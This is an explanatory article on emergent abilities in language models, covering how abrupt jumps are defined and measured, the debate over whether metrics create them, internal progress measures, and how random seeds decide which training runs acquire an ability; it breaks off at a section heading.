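# Indicators of emergent abilities in language models, and how performance metrics relate to what happens inside the model

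## What is an emergent ability, and what would count as an indicator of one?

An ability is emergent if larger or longer-trained language models have it, smaller or less-trained ones lack it, and the weaker models' scores gave no sign that it would appear. The standard example is adding three-digit numbers. An indicator is any measurable quantity whose change accompanies the appearance of such an ability, such as a finer-grained score, the model's loss or the state of some component inside the network. Indicators are of practical interest for forecasting. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that if an ability can appear after a small increase in size or training time, tests of a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one.

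### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, then nudges the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, so that the right token becomes a little more probable. One such adjustment is a training step. The usual measure of progress is the pretraining loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token of held-out text, meaning text it did not train on:

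L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

If a model assigns the right token a probability of one half, its loss at that position is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms); at a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6 nats. Training at this stage only lowers the average of these losses, with no separate goal for arithmetic or translation, so the model acquires all its abilities at this stage while lowering that average.

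A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and often the order of its data. Pythia, a family of openly published language models, has many checkpoints and runs with different seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five Pythia sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at every power of two up to step 512, then one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. Researchers can use these checkpoints to check at which step an ability appeared and whether it appeared at the same step under other seeds.

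Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer in turn adds to these numbers. For each position, an attention head computes weights over the earlier positions and copies information, mostly from those with high weight, into the current position. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit in language models needs two attention heads. In the sequence A B C A B, a previous-token head in an early layer marks each position with the token before it, so C carries the mark "after B". At the second B, an induction head in a later layer reads from the position with that mark and raises the probability that C comes next.

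### The definition and its loose ends

The term "emergent ability" became standard for language models with Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is absent from smaller models and "present in larger models", and they add that it therefore could not have been predicted by extending the trend of the smaller ones. They contrast this with pretraining loss, which falls along a smooth curve that researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. When an emergent ability is plotted against model size, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it.

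Wei and colleagues' arithmetic example comes from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The task combines addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the ability, and Wei and colleagues note that better data, for instance, might bring the same ability to a smaller model. The thresholds they list range from 40 million parameters, for eight-digit addition after training on written-out intermediate steps, to 540 billion for Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had failed Word in Context at 175 billion parameters, and its developers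 suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with the same general design and three times the size, scored above chance.

By definition, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. The second condition depends on what forecasters know how to measure, so it can stop being true once someone finds a better measurement. Much of the work on indicators is a search for such measurements.

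Deciding whether an ability is present also requires a threshold, and researchers choose different ones. Wei and colleagues look for a score well above random guessing. Baherwani and colleagues count an ability as present if the correct next token is the model's single most probable one at the last checkpoint. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measures copying by how much better a model predicts random text when the text repeats, and requires an advantage of at least 2 nats. Howe first set the threshold at half of each run's own maximum, but dropped that rule after a late outlier in one run made it fail. Any claim that an indicator moved before the ability appeared depends on how well the ability is dated.

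Some researchers require more than a jump in performance before they call an ability emergent. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), what emerges is a structure the model has learned, and the outward sign is that several tasks that depend on it improve together. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) go further and require a simplified description of the network's internal workings that explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci adopt this standard in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it. Under this stricter standard, an internal indicator is part of the evidence that an ability is emergent, as well as an early sign of it.

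### Across sizes and within one run

A jump is an abrupt rise in a measured score as model size or training time increases. Plots of the two cases look similar but come from different experiments. Each point on a model-size curve, such as those of Wei and colleagues, represents a separate, finished model, while each point on a training-time curve represents a checkpoint of the same model.

Evidence about how an ability changes with model size does not establish how it changes during training, or vice versa. Suppose that every model acquires an ability abruptly during training, that larger models acquire it sooner, and that all runs stop at the same step. Small models will then finish without the ability and large ones with it. A plot of the ability against size will show a jump, even though no particular size is special and the small models might only have needed more training. Baherwani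 and colleagues found something close to this in Pythia. Models learned to continue a repeated sequence abruptly during training, at different steps for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. At the smaller sizes, some seeds had not acquired the ability by the last checkpoint, while all ten had at 160 million and at 410 million parameters.

Sometimes, though, size does set a limit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to count upwards and tested them on sequences longer than any in training. Single-layer networks scored almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sequences under every seed, however wide they were. No seed succeeded until the networks had more layers.

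The axes also differ in what researchers can observe. Within a training run, they can follow a particular attention head from checkpoint to checkpoint and watch it take on its role. They can't follow a head from the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to the 175-billion-parameter one, because the two were trained separately. A precursor is an indicator that changes before the ability shows in behaviour. "Before" has its ordinary meaning only on the time axis; across sizes, it has to mean "in a smaller model". Howe describes forecasting across sizes as "orthogonal" to forecasting within a run. The difference matters because the worry about emergence began with curves across sizes, while researchers mostly look for precursors within single runs.

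### Putting a number on a jump

Srivastava and colleagues, who assembled BIG-bench in 2022, made an early attempt to quantify jumps across sizes. They used two measures, which Zhao and colleagues restate. Line up the scores of a family of models from smallest to largest and let d be the difference between each score and the next. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes from a smaller model than the lowest. Then:

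linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

One very large step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so a curve with a jump has low linearity and high breakthroughness. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the breakthroughness is 8.5. The other two rows below are made-up curves for comparison.

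| Scores, smallest to largest model (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 33.3, 61.7, 90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 5, 5, 6, 90 | 1.8 | 85 |

Most people would call both of the lower curves a jump, yet their breakthroughness differs by a factor of ten. Breakthroughness is calculated by dividing by the typical small step, so when only a few models are available, slight noise in the flat part of the curve determines the result, and any cut-off is hard to defend. Berti and colleagues use their example to object to a later analysis of BIG-bench that recognised emergence only when the score was above 100.

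A second difficulty is that both measures, breakthroughness and linearity, describe a single curve, which researchers usually draw through one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 seeds at each size on their counting task, all with the same data and settings. They could pick out seeds whose curves had high breakthroughness and others whose curves had high linearity. A high value on either measure may therefore reflect random variation between runs as much as the nature of the task. Both measures are also calculated only from scores, so they can't show what changed inside the models.

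### Four kinds of indicator

Indicators differ mainly in how much a researcher must know before using them.

Finer scores of a model's output, such as partial credit or the probability the model gave to the correct answer, replace right-or-wrong marking and require only a test for the ability. Wei and colleagues tried this on six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that the probability of the correct answer was already improving in small models whose ordinary scores were near chance. Other researchers have gone further and argued that the scoring produces many of the jumps. Wei and colleagues concluded more modestly that the graded score did not explain why the ordinary score rose sharply and could not be used to predict the model size at which it would.

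Pretraining loss is even easier to obtain, since every training run records it and no one has to decide in advance which ability to look for. But it is an average over all tokens, so an ability that helps with one token in ten thousand can appear without visibly changing the loss curve.

Signals tied to a known circuit are at the other extreme. For the induction circuit, a researcher can track how much attention a head pays during training to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This requires researchers to have already worked out the circuit. They have done so most completely in small networks that show grokking, generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data.

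The remaining kind of indicator is a general measurement of the network that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Effective rank, for example, measures how many directions a set of internal representations effectively uses. The local learning coefficient measures a model's effective complexity by how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases. Because these quantities apply to any network, a change in one doesn't show which ability is forming, or whether one is forming at all.

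### Four tests

Whether an indicator changes before the ability does is the easiest thing to check, though the spacing of checkpoints limits the precision. If both change between steps 4,000 and 5,000 of a Pythia run, we can't tell from the saved checkpoints which changed first.

An indicator should change before the ability appears, and it should not change when no ability follows. Testing this second property, specificity, requires runs in which the ability never appears, and researchers seldom have any. Howe created some by training small transformers under conditions in which induction could not form. In one artificial language, where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the previous-token head formed anyway and gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. The head is part of the induction circuit and forms early, but it also has other uses.

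An indicator is faithful if it tracks the mechanism behind the ability, not something that merely rises alongside it. Correlation is weak evidence of faithfulness, because so many quantities drift in one direction during training that almost any two curves will agree over some stretch. Interventions such as activation patching give stronger evidence. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal value in one model run with the value from another and observes whether the behaviour changes. If the quantity behind an indicator can change a lot without affecting the ability, the indicator is probably tracking something else.

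The last test is lead time, the number of training steps between an indicator's alarm and the appearance of the ability. Under Howe's rules, the forecaster sees only the part of the run that has already happened and may raise one alarm, which gets no credit if it comes after the ability appears. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which an alarm went off. Howe also insists on reporting lead time next to any correlation, because a rule that detects each ability only as it appears gives no warning but can still rank runs perfectly from earliest to latest.

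### The question about progress measures

A progress measure is a quantity that changes gradually as the mechanism behind an ability forms, even while the score stays flat. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list as an open question whether researchers can find progress measures that explain emergent abilities, perhaps by examining a network's internals. They also ask how to establish that these measures are faithful enough to predict when an ability will emerge.

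Faithfulness is required because a quantity can change smoothly and predictably without capturing progress on the ability, and forecasting such a quantity well does not help forecast the ability. Anwar and colleagues thought it unclear whether any measure proposed up to then was faithful, and they saw too little evidence that suitable measures exist for every ability called emergent. They also held that finding a smooth measure does not make an ability any less emergent, but means that someone who knew beforehand what to measure could have predicted the learning.

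Indicators are hard to identify before the ability emerges. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers work out the mechanism in a fully trained model, derive a measure from it, and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. This requires a model that already has the ability. The measure can still be useful for the next run or the next larger model if the mechanism forms in the same way there, which has to be verified. Barez and colleagues judge nearly all the evidence so far for internal early warnings to be retrospective in this sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists finding progress measures automatically and validating them causally among the open problems.

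## How much of a sudden jump comes from the way performance is scored?

Scoring answers only as right or wrong can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, with scores staying near zero and then rising sharply. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported emergent abilities could have arisen this way, with no abrupt change in the models. Researchers should therefore check whether the scoring produced a jump before they look for its cause inside the network.

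### Ten tokens, all of them right

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer is L tokens long (L stands for length here, not for loss). If the errors are independent of one another, the probability of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

P(whole answer right) ≈ p^L

An exact-match score gives one mark for a perfect answer and nothing for any other, so p^L is also the average score such a model will get. If the marker counts wrong tokens instead, the expected count is about L(1 − p), which changes in a straight line with p. For an answer of ten tokens:

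| p | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

An improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors but adds about 80 points.

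To connect this with model size, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. Since p = exp(−loss), the exact-match score becomes

P(whole answer right) ≈ exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

The power law is an illustration, and the argument works for any smoothly falling loss. A small test also makes the curve look more abrupt. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. A shortage of large models has a similar effect, because it leaves only one or two points on the steep part of the curve.

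The independence assumption is false, as the paper acknowledges. When adding numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. For exact match to climb from 10 to 90 per cent, L times the loss per token has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 22, whatever the length of the answer. Average loss on ordinary text falls nowhere near that fast as models grow. So if a model family makes this climb within a tenfold increase in size, its loss on the answer's tokens must have dropped steeply over the same range. Under the power law, a longer answer moves the climb to larger models but does not make it steeper on the usual logarithmic size axis. The formula explains why a score can stay near zero while the model improves, but not why the loss on some tasks falls so much faster than the loss on text in general.

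### Marking the same outputs differently

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on the best-known case, arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, using the four sizes available to them, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the answers by exact match, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

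They also returned to exact match and generated more test questions. Every model in the family, including the smallest, scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, much as p^L predicts. The small models had been getting some sums entirely right, but too rarely for a short test to detect. This is the more persuasive of the two results because critics can't attribute it to a more lenient metric.

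"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" computed breakthroughness, a measure of how suddenly performance improves with scale, for every published combination of task, metric and model family in BIG-bench. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the entries. The multiple-choice grade gives a mark if the correct option receives the highest probability. The LaMDA models had jumped on some tasks under this metric, but the jumps disappeared when those tasks were scored with the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so it changes gradually as the probabilities do.

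The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses each metric. Multiple choice and exact match are very common, so they would account for many of the emergent abilities on a list even if the metric had no effect. The LaMDA comparison avoids this problem because it holds the tasks and models fixed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also point out that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families produce tens of thousands of curves, some of which will show a jump by chance.

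Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild an image, on a standard set of photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single images, but abruptly when a point required three correct classifications in a row. A convolutional network for handwritten digits behaved similarly when a point required six, eight or ten correct classifications.

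These experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. They can't establish how many of the reported jumps in language models arise this way, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say explicitly that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### From log-probability to a multiple-choice mark

The p^L argument does not apply to multiple-choice questions, because the model makes only one choice. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

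The calculation starts from the log-probability of the correct option, out of everything the model could have written. Exponentiating it gives a probability. The next step divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise. A made-up question with four options shows what can happen along the way:

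| Step | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Correct option's share | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, but still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rose even more. A probability above one half guarantees a correct answer. Below that, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. With 0.40 on the correct option, the model is right if the rest is spread evenly and wrong if it all goes to one wrong option.

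Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues correlated the score on each question with training compute across models in the same family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log-probability of the correct option. Only 40 per cent did when they used the correct option's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Converting these shares to Brier scores changed little, but converting them to accuracy lowered the correlations further. They found the same order on most of the other benchmarks and model families.

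So most of the predictability is lost when the wrong options enter the calculation. Fluctuations in their probabilities don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another has no effect on accuracy if both remain far less likely than the correct one, but it decides whether the model gets the question right if one of them is close. A forecaster would therefore need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, not just their average probability across the benchmark. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute, which is somewhat encouraging. For a given probability of the correct option, however, the probability of the wrong ones still varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left the forecasting to others.

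The 2024 paper shows that a Brier score can be continuous and still follow compute poorly on individual questions, so a smooth score doesn't necessarily give forecasters the predictability they need. This complicates the 2023 paper's result, in which switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear and suggested that a continuous score was the remedy.

### Measuring very rare successes

For tasks in which the model writes its own answer, letting it try many more times can reveal small improvements without relaxing the strict pass mark. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) call their version of this method PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. For each question, they draw random answers from the model until r of them have passed, with r as low as 1 or 2, and estimate the success probability as r/K, where K is the number of answers drawn. With r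 = 1, a first success on attempt 8,000 gives an estimate of 1/8,000. They cap the number of attempts at up to 100,000. When r is 1, the estimate is noisy and on average too high, but it separates a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that never does.

The method can't handle multiple-choice tests, where blind guessing already succeeds a quarter of the time and swamps any small improvement.

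Hu and colleagues trained two series of models of seven sizes each, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. From the usual power law for loss they derived a formula for the success rate PU, of the same form as the one Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used:

PU ≈ exp(−c · N^(−α))

If the formula holds, log(−log PU) plotted against log N is a straight line, and one can extend the line to a larger model. They fitted it to the six smaller sizes, question by question, and used the loss on reference answers to help with questions that the small models almost never solved. Then they compared the forecast with the 2.4-billion-parameter model:

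| Task (model series) | Forecast success rate | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 0.05987 | 0.05990 | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 0.04402 | 0.04279 | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.00352 | 0.00346 | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.003112 | 0.002608 | 19% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. In Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an example of emergence, a model must name the film that a row of emoji describes. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 0.05 per cent error, the smallest of the four, but a single fit to the whole dataset missed the same number by 9 per cent. The largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters, and the forecast was for a model only 1.6 times as large. The forecast also did not cover performance after a jump, because the largest model still failed at least 94 per cent of the time. The experiment does show that improvement too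 small for an ordinary test to detect can be regular enough to extrapolate a short way.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later tested longer-range forecasts. It used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. It scored models by pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k as high as 10,000. It then forecast the score of the Pythia model trained with the most compute from checkpoints that used less. On GSM8K, forecasts based on training compute were reliable only if the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or about one and a half for the largest k.

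They also related pass rates to the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution. The constants in this relation settled much sooner, with checkpoints that used up to five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but the resulting forecasts were only about as accurate as the others. The relation also requires the large model's own probability for the reference solution, so someone who hasn't trained that model has to predict this probability first.

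### Many steps or several circuits?

Measuring success rates finely enough to give small models nonzero scores also shows how performance grows before the apparent jump. Hu and colleagues studied eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must follow an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the plot of log(−log PU) against log N bent downwards instead of following a straight line, which means that improvement sped up as models grew, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded even in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

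A common explanation for emergence is that hard tasks have many steps, all of which must go right. Hu and colleagues proved that this explanation predicts the wrong shape. Suppose that each step follows the formula with its own constants. The success probabilities multiply, so their negative logarithms add:

−log PU = Σ cᵢ · N^(−αᵢ)

How fast this sum falls depends on a weighted average of the exponents αᵢ, in which each step's weight is its current share of the sum. Steps that improve quickly soon contribute almost nothing, so the slowest step comes to dominate and the curve bends towards slower improvement. If all steps improve at the same rate, as in the p^L model, the curve stays straight. Multiplying many steps can explain a long stretch near zero, but under these assumptions it can't explain acceleration on this scale.

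Their alternative is that a model contains several circuits for the same task and succeeds if any one of them works. Then −log PU is the smallest of the terms instead of their sum. A circuit that is nearly useless in small models but improves faster with size will eventually overtake the others, and the curve steepens at that point. The idea comes from an explanation of grokking in which a circuit that generalises gradually replaces one that memorises.

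The evidence for this is weak. Hu and colleagues found that a smoothed curve for two circuits fit the data better than the straight line. But a better fit was close to guaranteed, because the curve has four adjustable constants and the line has two, there were at most seven model sizes, and each task had 20 questions. They did not look for the two circuits inside any model, and they describe their own validation as superficial. The proof about multiple steps is more useful than the fit, because it rules out a popular explanation for one kind of curve wherever the proof's assumptions hold.

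### Opposite trends in one average

Averaging over questions can also hide change. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy stayed roughly flat up to about 3 × 10²² training operations and then rose sharply. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and gave each answer a continuous score, the squared gap between 1 and the correct option's share of the probability, negated so that higher is better.

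On the hardest questions, performance followed a U-shape, falling and then rising as models got larger. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse, and then improved for good. Below the threshold, the two trends roughly offset each other, so the average hardly changed. The sharp rise began at about the size where performance on the easiest questions started improving again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in five BIG-bench tasks.

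One of the hard questions is how, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat *doesn't* flow. Models below the threshold gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18 and the option that would be correct without the negation 0.29. A model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the "doesn't" will do worse than random guessing. Wu and Lo suggest that the dip on easy questions is linked to double descent, a pattern in which a network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They did not test this explanation.

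They defined a question's difficulty by how badly the models below the threshold did on it. Some of the hard group's recovery in larger models could therefore be regression to the mean, since models that weren't used to sort the questions will do better on those that seemed hard partly by chance. But the same effect would make performance on the easy group decline above the threshold, and it improved.

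Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It fits separate curves to the easy and hard groups below the threshold, extends both, averages them and converts the result to accuracy. On MMLU, the forecast rose sharply where a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models did not. They picked the threshold by eye from the complete curve and chose the form of the two fitted curves after seeing the patterns, so the test was not blind. They also warn that some emergent abilities may not show these opposing trends.

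In their data, using the continuous score removed the jump for a BIG-bench set on Persian, but not for MMLU or arithmetic.

### Smooth in hindsight

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends the original claim against the charge that emergence is a mirage. Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so partial credit for 37 is no use to them. A smoother metric would be valuable if it let researchers predict the exact-match score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it did. Hu and colleagues, and later Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, have since supplied some evidence for such predictions over limited distances. Wei also points to jumps that remain when the metric changes. On a BIG-bench task that asks models to transliterate text into the phonetic alphabet, even the loss on the correct answer has a large kink that breaks the trend of the smaller models.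 On other tasks, several metrics that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same model size.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the mirage argument gives no way to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. In the same article, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said the literature still contains jumps even for single-step predictions and continuous metrics.

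The computer scientist Boaz Barak raises the objection that matters most for indicators in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He accepts the mathematics of the mirage argument and illustrates it with an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher in training. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle still goes from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. A coach can see this coming by measuring the height of the jumps, but only because the coach knows that height is the thing to measure. Many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, require several things to go right together, and we may not know how to split such a task into simpler, predictable parts before some model has solved it. Even with an exact forecast of a larger model's loss, we might therefore not be able to predict which new tasks it will solve.

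Barak seems right on this point, as the arithmetic experiments illustrate. Edit distance works for sums because we know in advance what the correct digits are and that each one counts. It is much less clear what a half-right answer looks like for a task such as finding a flaw in a long proof. A smooth score found only afterwards has the same weakness as the retrospective internal measures that Barez and colleagues describe.

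Studies of how models change during training also find fast changes under continuous scores. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measures the difference between their log-probabilities. For most grammatical phenomena, this difference grew over the same stretch of training as accuracy did, while the training loss fell smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics, including word length and the spread of the data around its mean, at a point where the loss curve has no break. That paper attributes the breaks to an internal reorganisation, but word length is a property of text, so a sudden change in it doesn't identify what changed in the weights. Zhao and colleagues' work on random seeds also found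 jumps that remain under a continuous score.

### From the score to the inside of the network

A jump in exact match is weak evidence of an abrupt change inside a model. For an answer of L tokens, the exact-match score is about p^L, which can stay near zero for a long time while p, the probability of getting each token right, rises steadily. A researcher who wants to claim an abrupt internal change first has to rule out the metric as the cause of the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the jump.

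A smooth score is equally weak evidence that a mechanism formed gradually. GPT-3's edit-distance curve is smooth across model sizes, but each model could have learned to add abruptly during its own training. Averaging can also hide sudden changes within a single training run. If a model learns a hundred small facts, each in an instant but at different times, its average score on them rises gradually.

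A model can also earn partial credit through a different mechanism from the one that eventually solves the task. In the sum 4,217 + 3,568 = 7,785, a model that adds only the leading digits gets the first digit right without being able to carry. Getting better at such estimates would improve its edit distance but would not help it carry, which a perfect answer requires. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with their very small success rates. Some of the film titles in Emoji Movie are common words such as "it", which a small model will produce by accident given enough attempts. Large and small models had similar success rates on these items, so the team removed nine of the original 50 questions. Otherwise, accidental hits would have looked like early signs of an ability.

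If the circuits hypothesis is correct, forecasting is even harder. The early part of a smooth curve would reflect the circuit that works best in small models, while the performance of large models would depend on another circuit that contributes almost nothing to the early scores. Hu and colleagues conclude that forecasters who don't know the mechanism may fit a curve to early improvement that stops applying once a stronger circuit takes over.

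## How far does chance decide whether an ability appears?

For some abilities, over a limited range of model sizes, chance decides whether a trained model has the ability. One network can solve a task that another with the same design, data and number of training steps fails, because the two started from different random weights or saw the data in a different order. Most published curves of ability against size have only one training run per size, so a jump may come from luck as well as from size or scoring.

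### Hundreds of copies of one small network

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who first published it as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) and revised it in 2026. They trained small transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers whose digits carry position labels and writes the answer backwards. The counting examples had lengths of up to 30 in training and 60 in the test. For addition, the lengths were 35 and 40. At each network size, they trained 250 copies on counting and 200 on addition, changing only the random seed.

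At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer sequences and one with accuracy near zero. Zhao and colleagues show this bimodal (two-peaked) distribution in histograms of the runs' scores. With 200 or 250 runs at each size, peaks this far apart are unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

These accuracies come from exact match, which can itself create jumps. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each run by its worst token:

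worst-token probability = average over test sequences of the lowest p(correct token | earlier tokens)

worst-token error = average over test sequences of the highest −log p(correct token | earlier tokens)

They chose the worst token because mistakes are rare, and one bad token in a count of 60 ruins the answer but barely changes the average over tokens. Both scores are continuous, and neither compounds with length as exact match does. If every correct token has probability 0.9, the worst-token probability is 0.9 for an answer of any length.

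The runs still formed two clusters. The probability version is weak evidence of two distinct outcomes, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and would pile up at both ends even if the runs' log-odds were spread widely around a single centre. The error version has no upper limit, so failed runs can spread out. On addition, they still formed a separate peak at the sizes where accuracy was most clearly split. On counting, they formed only a wide bump above a long tail, partly because few runs failed (about a quarter in the most divided setting). The case for two distinct outcomes is therefore stronger for addition.

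### How a gradual change in the odds produces a jump

Suppose that a successful run scores 0.9, a failed run scores 0, and the chance of success rises with model size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The mean score rises gradually, while the typical run goes from complete failure to success between sizes 2 and 3. In general, if q is the chance that a run succeeds, the mean is q times the average score of successful runs plus (1 − q) times the average score of failed runs.

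Suppose a researcher trains one model at each size. Even with the same seed, networks of different sizes get unrelated starting weights, so the curve is in effect four independent draws. It has a single clean jump about 71 per cent of the time, most often between sizes 2 and 3 (34 per cent), but also between 3 and 4 (23 per cent) or 1 and 2 (15 per cent). About a quarter of the curves drop somewhere, because a smaller model succeeded and a larger one failed. This is how Zhao and colleagues could find abrupt curves with some seeds and nearly straight ones with others on the same task.

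Their addition results follow the example fairly closely. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the mean changed more smoothly. The share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs also rose gradually for the most part.

Widening a network can also make it less likely to learn to count. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting networks without adding layers, mean accuracy fell and later recovered. The mean fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, meaning they scored above 50 per cent. Accuracy among the successful runs kept rising throughout, which the mean alone would not have shown.

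### When success becomes possible and when it becomes usual
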